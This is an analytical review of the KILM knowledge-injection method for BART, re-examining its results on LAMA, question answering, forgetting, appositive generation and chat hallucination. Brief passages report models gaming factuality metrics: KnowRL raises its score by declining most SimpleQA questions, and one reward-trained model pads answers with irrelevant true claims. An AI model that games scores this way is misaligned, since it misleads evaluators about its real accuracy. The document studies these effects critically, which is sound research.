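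These results are weak evidence of how many facts BART can recall, because the test supplies the description of every candidate and BART only has to pick the one that fits. A reader who had never heard of the Wabash could work out that "Tributary of the Ohio" suits a passage about rivers better than a description of a city does.

BART+Merge was trained on the same descriptions but did worse than the original BART. Xu and colleagues conclude that KILM succeeded here mainly because of its structure rather than the added data. The evidence supports this conclusion, but the test also favours KILM, because KILM scored the candidates in the same format as in training, while the other two models scored them without the markers.

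Entity frequency mattered here too. The gap between KILM and BLINK narrowed when Xu and colleagues limited the test to entities that had appeared more often in KILM's training.

### Questions with and without examples

Xu and colleagues also tested KILM on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions without fine-tuning it on questions. Each input contained a question followed by a blank for the answer, and some inputs began with example questions and answers. The table gives the change in exact match from the original BART-large, in percentage points.

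| Model and input | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILM, no examples | −3.3 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| KILM, one example | +0.7 | +4.0 | +3.4 |
| KILM, five examples | +4.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| KILM with larger data, no examples | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| KILM with larger data, five examples | +5.1 | +7.1 | +10.6 |

The KILM paper concludes that the training made BART better at both using examples and storing facts. The results fit the first claim better. If BART had gained knowledge that was useful for these questions, one would expect some improvement without examples too, but the main version got worse and the version trained on more data hardly changed. BART may have stored relevant facts but needed examples to show it what kind of answer to give.

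The examples could also have contained the answers. For each test question, a search program retrieved the most similarly worded questions from the training set as examples. Patrick Lewis and colleagues found that about 30% of the test questions have a near-duplicate in the training set, which the search would tend to find. Returning the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, whereas BART-large with KILM scored 7.8% with one example. Copying answers from the examples a little more often would be enough to produce KILM's gain.

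BART+Merge improved similarly when given examples, and scored slightly higher than KILM on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. So KILM's format is not necessary for the improvement. More training on Wikipedia without the descriptions might have been enough, but no experiment tested that.

### Birth dates and birthplaces

A test with no examples or candidate descriptions better indicates what BART can recall by itself. Xu and colleagues used LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues' *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Its Google-RE section covers the kind of biographical detail that BART often invents, with 2,937 birthplaces, 1,825 birth dates and 765 places of death, according to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021). A typical item gives a person's name followed by "was born in" and a blank.

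Xu and colleagues kept only the items whose answer is a single token for BART, and required BART to produce exactly that token. The other parts of LAMA cover a wider range of Wikidata facts (T-REx), common-sense relations (ConceptNet) and rewritten SQuAD questions.

| Model | Google-RE | SQuAD | T-REx | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 5.70% | 6.29% | 22.14% | 13.88% |
| BART+Merge | 5.50% | 7.69% | 24.98% | 13.03% |
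| BART-base with KILM | 4.02% | 8.39% | 23.41% | 12.80% |
| BART-large | 7.76% | 11.19% | 26.00% | 16.07% |
| BART-large with KILM | 6.83% | 11.19% | 26.14% | 16.96% |
| BART-large with KILM, larger data | 3.10% | 12.94% | 24.99% | 16.22% |

On Google-RE, BART-base lost about three in ten of its correct answers after KILM training. BART-large lost about one in eight with the main version of KILM and three in five with the version trained on more data. The original models already got more than nine in ten answers wrong, so these losses amount to few answers. But KILM did not fix BART's errors about when and where people were born, even though human judges found fewer invented facts in its short descriptions of entities and its chat replies.

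Xu and colleagues write that scores improved on every part of LAMA except Google-RE, but in their figures BART-base got worse on ConceptNet, and BART-large's SQuAD score did not change with the main version. The SQuAD gains are also small in absolute terms. Petroni and colleagues selected only 305 questions for that part, so BART-base's gain of 2.1 points amounts to about six more correct answers.

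The KILM paper explains the Google-RE result by the content of the descriptions. Wikipedia's short descriptions of people mostly give a nationality and an occupation, and many are nearly identical, as with the two American actors. Learning that somebody is an American actor doesn't help BART produce a birth year.

This explains why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell. BART+Merge learned from the same descriptions and lost only 0.2 points, compared with 1.7 for KILM on the same base model. Both models also kept training on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, which for biographies usually include the date of birth. The decline seems to have more to do with how KILM presents the descriptions than with what they contain. Perhaps BART learned to expect a nationality and an occupation after a person's name, which interfered with its recall of other facts about the person. Xu and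 colleagues did not publish the model's wrong answers, which might have shown, for example, whether BART was giving countries instead of cities.

Some of the answers that BART lost may have been guesses rather than knowledge. Poerner and colleagues included Google-RE's places of birth and death among the facts that a model can sometimes guess from a person's name. If KILM made BART less likely to guess a city from a name, the score would fall even if BART had forgotten nothing. The exact year of birth is much harder to guess from a name, so separate scores for places and dates would help to settle this, but Xu and colleagues report only the combined figure.

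Another injection method also scored low on Google-RE. In figures that Xu and colleagues collected from earlier papers, ERNIE, a version of BERT with added information about entities, scored 6.62%, against 9.12% for BERT itself. LM-CORE, which gives the model relevant facts from an external source, reached 23.13%. Xu and colleagues caution that LAMA scores are not comparable across models that split text into tokens differently, but the size of LM-CORE's lead suggests that supplying a birth date as text works better than relying on a small model to have stored it.

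### Whether BART forgot anything

In their conclusion, Xu and colleagues write that KILM improves BART "while not causing catastrophic forgetting" of the knowledge in the original model. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. They support the claim with results on news summaries and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

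| Model | GLUE average | XSum, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 83.3 | 40.83 | 42.79 |
| BART-base with KILM | 83.8 | 40.76 | 42.86 |
| BART-large | 87.1 | 45.17 | 44.14 |
| BART-large with KILM | 87.7 | 45.07 | 43.15 |

The scores are mostly stable. BART-large's gain on GLUE comes almost entirely from two of the eight tasks, and its scores fell slightly on four others. Its summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles scored a point lower. Xu and colleagues count this drop among the small differences, though it is statistically significant.

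These tests show that KILM left BART's general skills largely intact, although Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on every task before measuring it, so a model could relearn a skill that it had partly lost. The tests are not good measures of factual knowledge. None of the GLUE tasks tests recall of facts such as where a person was born. A summary could contain such a detail, but ROUGE doesn't measure whether it is true. Xu and colleagues did not check whether KILM changed the number of false names or dates in XSum summaries.

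In their appendix, they conclude from the LAMA and question-answering results that "catastrophic forgetting of some specific knowledge is unavoidable", especially with the larger data. This fits the evidence better than the claim in the main text, which would be sound if it covered only general language skills. But the paper's conclusion extends that claim to knowledge, and scores clearly fell on some of the tests that measure knowledge most directly.

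Average scores can also hide forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) separates the questions a model newly gets right after extra training from those it newly gets wrong:

change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong

BART-large's score on T-REx rose by 0.14 points with KILM. It could have gained correct answers on 0.14% of the items and lost none, or gained them on 5.14% and lost them on 5%. Xu and colleagues report only total scores, so their results don't show whether BART forgot some facts, even where its score stayed level.

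A model can score lower even though the facts are still in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model trained only on new facts stopped recalling old ones, then began to recall them again as the same training continued. It never saw the old facts again, so they must have survived in its weights. Something similar may have happened with the questions on which BART did worse without examples but better with them.

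The Google-RE result looks less like a temporary dip. The larger-data version was trained for longer and scored lower, though its training text was also different. In the 2026 experiments, recall recovered in a pretrained language model only if the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. KILM's descriptions of people don't meet that condition, because a name is often a clue to nationality. The comparison is loose because KILM mixed its new facts with ordinary Wikipedia text, which could have retrained BART on some of the old ones.

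## KILM's descriptions of people and organisations

LAMA tests whether a model can fill in a single missing word, such as a birth year, whereas KILM trains BART to write a whole description after a name. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested appositive generation, which is closer to that training. An appositive is a phrase next to a name that describes who or what is named, such as "former Minister of Finance in Ukraine" after the name Natalie Jaresko. Human judges accepted more of BART's texts as true after KILM training. But BART also described people and organisations much more often, and nearly half of its texts still failed the check.

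### ApposCorpus

The test sentences come from *The ApposCorpus*, a dataset in four languages. Kementchedjhieva, Lu and Tetreault (2020) built most of it automatically from Wikipedia. They parsed each sentence to find phrases that explain a linked name and follow a comma or an opening parenthesis. They then replaced each phrase with a marker and kept the phrase as the reference answer. Up to 30% of the phrases they found contained only dates, usually of birth or death, and they kept just a tenth of those. The dataset therefore rarely requires a birth date, unlike Google-RE, where KILM made BART worse.

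They used the same method on news articles, then hired annotators to remove the mistakes. In a pilot study, about a third of the candidate phrases for people and half of those for organisations were wrong. The annotators did not check the Wikipedia part.

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared the words in appositives with each entity's Wikidata entry to find out which facts appositives state. Among the matching facts about people in English-language news, 20.9% were positions held, 15.9% were occupations and 10.1% were citizenships. For organisations, the most common fact was the type of organisation (23.1%). These shares describe a minority of the appositives, since only 29.3% of those about people in the news shared a word with any Wikidata fact. But most of the 100 unmatched Wikipedia appositives that the researchers read also gave details such as an occupation, a position or a country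 of origin, which were missing from Wikidata.

KILM's training data only partly suits this task. Most Wikipedia descriptions give a person's nationality and occupation, but news writers often mention a particular post, such as Jaresko's, which is more specific and can change from year to year.

### Two published examples

Xu and colleagues placed KILM's markers after a name and had BART-base fill the gap, without training it on appositives. The original BART had never been trained with the markers, so the researchers relied on its ordinary ability to restore missing text.

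The KILM paper gives two examples. One uses a 2013 Global Voices article, *Islamists Demand That Bangladesh's Women Stay at Home*, which reports on a rally in Dhaka by an alliance of women's rights groups and quotes Sultana Kamal, "a human rights activist". With that phrase removed, the original BART described Kamal as "the head of the alliance", and BART with KILM described her as "Bangladesh politician".

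According to CPD's *Advocate Sultana Kamal*, a profile from a Bangladeshi think tank, Kamal is a lawyer and human rights activist who led the organisation Ain o Salish Kendra from 2001 to 2016. Kamal also advised a caretaker government between October and December 2006, so "politician" has some basis, but it describes Kamal's career poorly. Both models' descriptions may have been guesses. The original BART could have taken "alliance" from the sentence, and the other model could have inferred the nationality from Dhaka or the name.

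The other example comes from The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar's Gramophone Record Collector*, which mentions the Burma Socialist Programme Party and gives its abbreviation, BSPP, in parentheses. This abbreviation is the reference appositive in ApposCorpus. The original BART filled the gap with "PSP". BART with KILM described the party as "founded in 1948 by Ne Win" and as one of Burma's two major parties in the 1980s and 1990s. The party was actually founded in 1962, with Ne Win as chairman, and was the country's only legal party from 1964 until 1988, when it changed its name.

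The original BART got an abbreviation wrong, while BART with KILM got the founding date, the party's standing and its period wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model still makes mistakes about dates and specific occupations. They selected these examples, so the examples can't show how common such mistakes are.

### How often the judges accepted the texts

For the main test, Xu and colleagues drew 50 sentences at random from each of four groups: organisations in news, organisations in Wikipedia, people in news and people in Wikipedia. Each sentence had an appositive in the original article, so the test did not cover the choice of which names to explain. Judges saw each sentence with both models' texts in random order. For each question, they could choose one text, both or neither, and each pair received three judgments. The judges searched the web to decide whether a text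 was hallucinated.

| Test sentences | Not hallucinated, BART-base | Not hallucinated, with KILM | Appositive, BART-base | Appositive, with KILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, news | 41.7% | 56.8% | 26.0% | 97.0% |
| People, news | 28.3% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| Organisations, Wikipedia | 49.7% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 98.0% |
| People, Wikipedia | 32.7% | 50.3% | 30.8% | 89.9% |

The share of texts without hallucination rose by 11 to 18 percentage points, equivalent to six to nine sentences out of 50 in each group. The judges still found hallucinations in 39% of KILM's texts about organisations in Wikipedia and 58% of those about people in the news.

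If a judge chose "both", each model got a point, and if a judge chose "neither", no model did. The share of judgments that rejected both texts is therefore

neither = 100% − (BART accepted) − (KILM accepted) + (both accepted)

For people in the news, the judges found both texts false in 100 − 28.3 − 42.0 = 29.7% of judgments, plus the percentage in which they accepted both. The minimum is therefore 29.7%, compared with 17.0% for people in Wikipedia and 1.5% for organisations in the news. For organisations in Wikipedia, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so the judges must have accepted both texts at least 10.7% of the time.

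This calculation assumes that all 150 judgments counted, three for each of the 50 sentences, but they may not have. A rate of 41.7% would require about 62.5 of the 150 judgments, which isn't a whole number, and several other rates have the same problem. Xu and colleagues may have dropped some judgments or collected extra ones, so the minimums are approximate.

The rates may also overstate the models' accuracy, because a judge who found both texts false might have picked the less false one instead of "neither".

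The judges also chose which text better suited the sentence, picking KILM's in 36% to 52% of judgments and the original BART's in 7% to 27%. For people in Wikipedia, the two shares add up to 47.6%, so the judges found neither text suitable in more than half of cases.

### Lower word overlap for people

Xu and colleagues got a different result with an automatic measure, the word overlap (F1) between each text and the phrase the article's writer had used. The table covers sentences whose reference appositive matches a Wikidata fact.

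| Model | Organisations, news | People, news | Organisations, Wikipedia | People, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 8.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| BART-base with KILM | 17.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| BART-large | 10.8 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| BART-large with KILM | 18.0 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

In both model sizes, KILM raised the scores for organisations and lowered them for people. On a wider set that includes appositives with no match in Wikidata, BART-base's score for people in the news fell further, from 11.7 to 7.2.

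Word overlap is a poor test of truth, because many different descriptions of a person can be correct. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested an earlier system that generated "a Russian painter" for Artyom Loskutov, while the journalist had written that Loskutov created an art movement called Monstration. The two phrases share no content words, and they considered the system's phrase too general rather than false. Some reference phrases don't describe the named entity at all. In one sample from Xu and colleagues, the reference for the basketball player Magic Johnson is "a rivalry that lasted throughout their professional careers", which describes Johnson's matchup with Larry Bird.

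Length may also have reduced the overlap. The descriptions in KILM's training data average about 14 words, whereas the English reference appositives average two to four tokens. A long, correct description contains many words that aren't in the reference, which lowers its F1. But long descriptions would lower the scores for organisations too, and most of those rose.

The content of the descriptions is a better explanation for the difference. Wikipedia's short descriptions of organisations usually give the type of organisation, which is also the fact news writers state most often. Descriptions of people match news text less well, since the writer may have mentioned a person's post or connection to somebody else in the story. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

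KILM may also have interfered with BART's recall of some facts about people, as it may have done on Google-RE. BART's original training text included Wikipedia, so BART may have memorised some of the missing phrases and stopped producing them after KILM training.

In the human evaluation, judges accepted more texts about people from BART with KILM than from BART alone, in both news and Wikipedia, although KILM did worse on people than on organisations. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues cite this evaluation as evidence that BART with KILM seems "less knowledgeable than BART on person-type entities", but it shows the opposite. Their claim fits the overlap scores better.

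Readers' preferences are not a reliable guide to truth either. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences with the original appositive and with one from their own system, and asked which version they would prefer to read in a news article. For people, the workers preferred the system's version 47.3% of the time and the original 46.3%. For organisations, they preferred the original by 66.0% to 26.5%. The workers were not asked to check facts, so they could have preferred a false description that was believable.

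### More true descriptions and more false ones

The original BART often filled the gap with something other than an appositive. For organisations in the news, it wrote an appositive only 26.0% of the time, yet the judges rated 41.7% of its texts as not hallucinated. If the judges answered both questions about the same texts, at least 15.7% of the texts were rated as not hallucinated but were not appositives. Some of these may have passed because they continued the sentence without making any claim about the organisation.

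The share of texts that were both appositives and true would be more useful. Xu and colleagues don't report it, but the two rates set limits on it. With KILM, 97.0% of the texts about organisations in the news were appositives and 56.8% were not hallucinated. At most 3.0% of the texts could have been true without being appositives, so at least 53.8% were true appositives. For the original BART, the figure can't be higher than 26.0%, because only 26.0% of its texts were appositives. The same reasoning gives limits for false appositives.

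| Test sentences | True appositives, BART-base | True appositives, with KILM | False appositives, BART-base | False appositives, with KILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, news | at most 26.0% | at least 53.8% | at most 26.0% | at least 40.2% |
| People, news | at most 28.3% | at least 36.0% | at most 48.0% | at least 52.0% |
| Organisations, Wikipedia | at most 48.5% | at least 59.0% | at most 48.5% | at least 37.0% |
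| People, Wikipedia | at most 30.8% | at least 40.2% | at most 30.8% | at least 39.6% |

KILM produced more true appositives than the original BART in all four groups. It also produced more false ones in three of them, and for organisations in Wikipedia the limits don't show whether it did. KILM wrote many more descriptions overall, so its improvement on this task did not come from omitting descriptions. A newspaper that printed them all would probably publish more false statements about people than with the original BART.

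Some of the improvement could still come from vagueness if KILM mostly replaced specific roles with general labels, as when it wrote "Bangladesh politician" instead of "the head of the alliance". The trained model's description of the Burmese party was very specific and also wrong, but nobody measured how detailed the texts were overall.

Longer descriptions can also lower KILM's acceptance rate if the judges reject a text for a single false detail, because each added detail is another chance for error. A model that gets each detail right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would have 80% of its one-detail descriptions accepted but only 41% of its four-detail descriptions (0.8⁴). KILM's share of correct details could therefore be higher than its share of accepted texts, but the judges would have had to mark each claim separately to measure this.

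The figures also don't show that an appositive from KILM is more likely to be true than one from the original BART. For people in the news, between 38% and 45% of KILM's appositives were true. For the original BART, the share could be anywhere up to 59%, depending on how many of its accepted texts were appositives. In the other three groups, the range of possible shares for the original BART is too wide to compare the two models.

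Xu and colleagues conclude from the human evaluation that BART has more knowledge about entities after KILM training. The rise in true appositives is consistent with this, and BART probably learned some of the 2.3 million descriptions. But the original BART may have stored facts that didn't appear in its output, because its training had not taught it to describe an entity after a name. The evaluation doesn't separate learning this form from learning the facts, because KILM taught both together and the judges did not rate BART+Merge, which had trained on the same descriptions as plain sentences. Showing the original BART a few examples of appositives before each test sentence would have made the comparison fairer. Alternatively, the models could be compared only on sentences where both wrote an appositive, which would require only the individual judgments already made.

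## KILM in conversation: fewer false claims or fewer claims

The appositive test required a description after every name, but in conversation a model can avoid false statements by keeping to opinions and small talk. Xu and colleagues tested KILM on chat replies, and judges found hallucinations in fewer of the replies that made factual claims. BART gave such replies about as often with KILM as without it. But nobody counted the claims in each reply, so fewer replies may have contained hallucinations because each reply made fewer claims.

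### Wizard of Wikipedia

For *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), Dinan, Roller and colleagues paired up crowdworkers to chat about 1,365 topics, such as bowling, podcasts and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One partner, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, played an expert and could read Wikipedia passages that the apprentice didn't see. Before replying, the wizard selected the most relevant sentence, or none. The researchers told wizards to work the information into an engaging reply instead of repeating it.

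The dataset has 22,311 conversations. One test set covers topics that also appear in the training conversations, and the other covers 58 topics that don't. A model playing the wizard usually receives Wikipedia text too, but Xu and colleagues withheld it. They fine-tuned BART, with and without prior KILM training, on the conversations alone, so the model had to take its facts from its weights or earlier messages.

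The 58 "unseen" topics are absent only from the fine-tuning data. Each has a Wikipedia article, so KILM's training data probably included descriptions of most of them. Many of the topics, such as bowling, are not named entities, so the results cover more than facts about people, organisations and places.

### The judges' ratings

Using the same procedure as in the appositive test, Xu and colleagues drew 100 samples from each test set and showed judges a reply from BART-base next to one from BART-base with KILM. The judges rated whether each reply was fluent and fitted the conversation, and whether it was informative, meaning that it contained checkable facts. They checked only the informative replies for hallucinations.

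| Rating | Seen topics, BART-base | Seen topics, with KILM | Unseen topics, BART-base | Unseen topics, with KILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 59.7% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Informative | 64.0% | 63.0% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| Not hallucinated (informative replies only) | 48.4% | 60.3% | 46.6% | 58.8% |

The share of informative replies without hallucination rose by about 12 points with KILM on both test sets. The gain is statistically significant on seen topics (p < 0.05) and narrowly misses the usual threshold on unseen ones (p < 0.07). Xu and colleagues write that KILM reduces hallucination "especially in unseen domains", but the two gains are almost equal and the evidence for unseen topics is slightly weaker. Even with KILM, about two in five informative replies failed the check.

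### Replies without facts

A reply with no checkable facts could not count as a success in the last row. But a model could still raise its score by replacing false statements with small talk, because those replies would be left out of the calculation. The second model in the opening section's precision example improved this way, without learning anything.

A newer model shows how large this effect can be. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested KnowRL, a training method that rewards a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. The released model declined most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but Amatya and colleagues note that the metric leaves out refusals, so declining by itself raises the score.

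For KILM, the published rates allow a rough check. If each hallucination rate covers that model's own informative replies, then

share informative and not hallucinated = (share informative) × (share of those not hallucinated)

| Out of 100 replies | Seen topics, BART-base | Seen topics, with KILM | Unseen topics, BART-base | Unseen topics, with KILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, not hallucinated | 31 | 38 | 33 | 41 |
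| Informative, hallucinated | 33 | 25 | 38 | 29 |
| Not informative | 36 | 37 | 30 | 31 |

(Some columns add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Small talk can't explain most of KILM's improvement. If KILM had only replaced false statements with small talk, replies would have moved from the second row to the third, and the first row would not have changed. But the first row rose by seven or eight replies and the third by only one. The counts are approximate because Xu and colleagues don't explain how they scored pairs in which only one reply was informative.

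### Fewer claims in each reply

A reply counts as informative whether it makes one claim or four, so a model can make fewer claims without lowering its informativeness score. If the judges reject a reply for any false claim, a reply with fewer claims is also more likely to pass.

Suppose every informative reply from one model makes two claims, and each claim has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the other. Then 49% of its replies contain no false claim (0.7²). A second model is equally accurate but makes only one claim in half of its replies. Its pass rate is

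0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 59.5%

This increase is nearly as large as KILM's on seen topics, although the second model has no more factual knowledge than the first. Both models have the same informativeness score, even though the second makes 105 true claims in 100 replies, compared with 140 for the first. The numbers are invented, but they show that making half a claim fewer per reply, on average, could produce almost all of KILM's improvement.

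Xu and colleagues print two pairs of replies, and in both the KILM version makes fewer claims. In a chat about *The Simpsons*, the original BART wrote that the show "was created by Homer Simpson and Matt Groening", although Homer Simpson is a character in it. BART with KILM named only Groening. This reply is better because it keeps the true claim and drops the false one. KILM may have taught BART that Homer Simpson is fictional, or BART may simply have named fewer people.

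In the other conversation, the original BART falsely wrote that skiing is "the most popular sport in the world". BART with KILM replied that it wasn't "a big fan of snow skiing", which gives no information about the sport. The judges would presumably have left this reply out of the hallucination rating.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues write that BART with KILM tends to hallucinate less "by including a bit less information in some cases". They don't report how many cases, and two selected examples can't show whether such replies were typical.

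To tell whether KILM is more accurate or just makes fewer claims, one would need the number of claims and the number of true claims per reply for both models. Average reply length would be a rough substitute, but Xu and colleagues don't report that either. A further test could end every conversation with a factual question, so that neither model could move to an easier subject.

### Counting claims in newer evaluations

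Researchers who train larger, decoder-only models to make fewer errors have run into the same problem. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers. One remedy was to penalise the new model when its answer made fewer claims than the original model's answer.

Amatya and colleagues report supported and unsupported claims per response separately. They also use a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. If a response makes T claims and evidence supports S of them, then

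P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is a fixed target, such as the typical number of claims in a response. In the invented example above, the first model averages 1.4 true claims out of 2, and the second averages 1.05 out of 1.5. With K = 2, these averages give the first model a score of 0.70 and the second 0.60. The second model would therefore look better on KILM's measure and worse on this one.

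Claim counts can mislead in the other direction if a model pads its answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards for precision and for the number of correct claims. Both measures rose, but partly because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Rewarding precision and relevance instead raised that figure to 54.4%. Precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of correct claims by 23%. An evaluation of chat replies would also need to check whether each claim responds to what the other person said.

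### Less accurate predictions of the human replies

KILM made BART worse on perplexity, a standard automatic measure for chat models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reply that the human wizard actually wrote. If the loss on a reply of n tokens is L, then

perplexity = exp(L / n)

A perplexity of 17 means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of an even choice among 17 candidates. Lower perplexity is better. The table also gives ROUGE-1, with the wizard's reply as the reference.

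| Model | Perplexity, seen | Perplexity, unseen | ROUGE-1, seen | ROUGE-1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 17.1 | 20.9 | 18.7 | 17.5 |
| BART+Merge | 21.4 | 26.8 | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| BART-base with KILM | 21.5 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 17.9 |
| BART-large | 14.2 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| BART-large with KILM | 18.9 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.8 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the human replies, arguing that many contain hallucinations and that a model that hallucinates less will therefore predict them less well. They cite *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), which compared wizards' replies with the Wikipedia text provided for them. Two linguists found unsupported content in 62% of a sample of 200 replies. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 replies found it in 74.4%.

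But unsupported content isn't necessarily false. Dziri and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if the Wikipedia text doesn't support it, "even if it is true in the real world", and they include opinions and personal experiences. About half of the hallucinations were subjective in this way. In a typical example, from a conversation printed in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), a wizard chatting about Elvis Presley mentions a grandfather who heard Elvis sing live in Memphis. Wikipedia could hardly support that, but it may well be true.

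Two other papers show how often wizards went beyond the text. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) reports that 44% of the training replies are in the first person, and that an automatic check found only 23% to follow from the evidence. *FaithDial* (2022) produced a cleaner dataset by rewriting the unsupported and uncooperative replies, which made up 79.1% of the original.

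Three experts who checked the replies' facts with Google reached a very different result. In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022), Sun, Shi and colleagues report that these experts gave the human replies 0.98 out of 1 for factuality on seen topics and 0.95 on unseen ones. False claims in the human replies are therefore probably too rare to account for much of the rise in perplexity. KILM may instead have lowered the probability BART assigns to opinions and personal stories, which would raise perplexity without making BART's output more truthful.

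Alternatively, the extra training may have made BART overconfident. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to the word that comes next, whereas ROUGE depends only on the words the model writes. KILM raised perplexity a good deal and ROUGE slightly, which fits this explanation, but nobody tested it.

A similar training method lowered perplexity on the same conversations. In *Knowledge Enhanced Fine-Tuning for Better Handling Unseen Entities in Dialogue Generation*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2021) worked with a small version of BlenderBot, an encoder-decoder pretrained on Reddit discussions. They hid the topic word in a message and trained the model to write that word's Wikipedia definition. They also trained it to rewrite the message with a more general word, such as "conference" for the name of a particular conference. Without any reference text, perplexity on unseen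 topics fell from 19.9 to 18.4, and the average human rating for knowledge rose from 1.37 to 1.62. Cui and colleagues trained on definitions and conversations at the same time, whereas KILM trained on descriptions first, which may explain the different results.

BART+Merge, which learned the same descriptions as plain sentences, had nearly the same perplexity and word overlap as BART-base with KILM. Xu and colleagues conclude that KILM's special format made no difference to how BART used the descriptions here. The format may have made no difference to hallucination either, but the judges didn't rate BART+Merge. As in KILM's other tests, the gain could come from the additional Wikipedia text rather than the descriptions.

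### Giving BART the text instead

Shuster and colleagues tested retrieval from Wikipedia with BART-large on the same dataset. In the RAG-Token version, BART predicts each token separately from each retrieved passage and combines the predictions. In FiD-RAG, the encoder processes each passage separately and the decoder attends to all of them together.

Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies per model on unseen topics. They recorded separately whether each reply contained some correct information and whether it contained something false.

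| Model | Some correct information | Some false information | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, no retrieval | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG, 5 passages | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG, 25 passages | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

With retrieval, the share of BART's replies with correct information more than doubled, while the share with false information fell by more than two thirds. A model that merely avoided facts would score lower in both of the first two columns, so this is strong evidence that BART was giving people more true information, even though the ratings don't count claims. The replies became somewhat less engaging, which Shuster and colleagues attribute to some models sticking too closely to the retrieved text.

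These gains are much larger than KILM's, although the studies used different judges, questions and model sizes. In one conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval wrote that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1977, but also called him the current manager of Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they wrote the paper.

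Their results also show that perplexity is a poor guide to factual accuracy. Giving RAG-Token 25 passages instead of five lowered its perplexity and raised its word overlap with the wizards' replies, but the judges found false information in its replies more often. A rise in perplexity is therefore compatible with fewer false claims, as Xu and colleagues suggest, even if their explanation for the rise is doubtful.

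BART can generate claims that its input text doesn't support. Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 68.5% of replies from DoHA, a BART-based model that reads the wizard's chosen passage, compared with 62% of the wizards' own replies. Another model, trained to stay close to the passage, had the lowest rate, at 36%. But 42% of its replies were uncooperative, and most of these copied large parts of the passage without responding to what the other person had written.

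### Training BART to reject false details

BART gave evasive replies even before anyone tried to reduce its hallucinations. Sun and colleagues had experts label 200 of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, and 6% began with "I don't know, but I do know that", followed by something unspecific about the topic. The original BART's skiing reply has almost the same form. BART may have learned the phrase in fine-tuning, because wizards use it too. One wizard, asked about Latin words, admits to knowing few and makes a general remark about the origins of English.

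About 24% of the replies were false or ambiguous, including one that dated *Jane Eyre* to 1891 instead of 1847. Another 27% were off the point or confused two subjects, and Sun and colleagues put the evasive replies in this group. In one reply, BART described Leonardo DiCaprio as a classical composer born in Rome in the 15th century. The experts considered only 32.5% of the replies satisfactory.

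Their remedy, MixCL, trains BART on true sentences with false details inserted. From a sentence stating that Thierry Henry grew up in Paris, for instance, a program can produce one that names Montreal. The training rewards BART for giving a high probability to the original words and a low probability to the inserted ones:

L_mix = −Σ_t [φ_t ln p_t + (1 − φ_t) ln(1 − p_t)]

Here p_t is the probability that BART gives to token t, and φ_t is 1 for an original token and 0 for an inserted one. Ordinary training would only raise the probability of "Paris", while this loss also directly lowers the probability of a plausible wrong answer. Some of the false details come from BART's own output, so the training can target mistakes that BART is likely to make. Sun and colleagues combined this loss with the usual training on conversations and added text repair on Wikipedia to limit forgetting.

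Three experts then rated 100 replies from each test set, scoring informativeness from 0 to 2 and factuality from 0 to 1. KnowBART is a version of BART-large that receives Wikipedia sentences selected by another model.

| Source of replies | Informativeness, seen | Factuality, seen | Informativeness, unseen | Factuality, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.51 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| BART with MixCL | 1.71 | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.87 |
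| KnowBART | 1.67 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| Humans | 1.84 | 0.98 | 1.83 | 0.95 |

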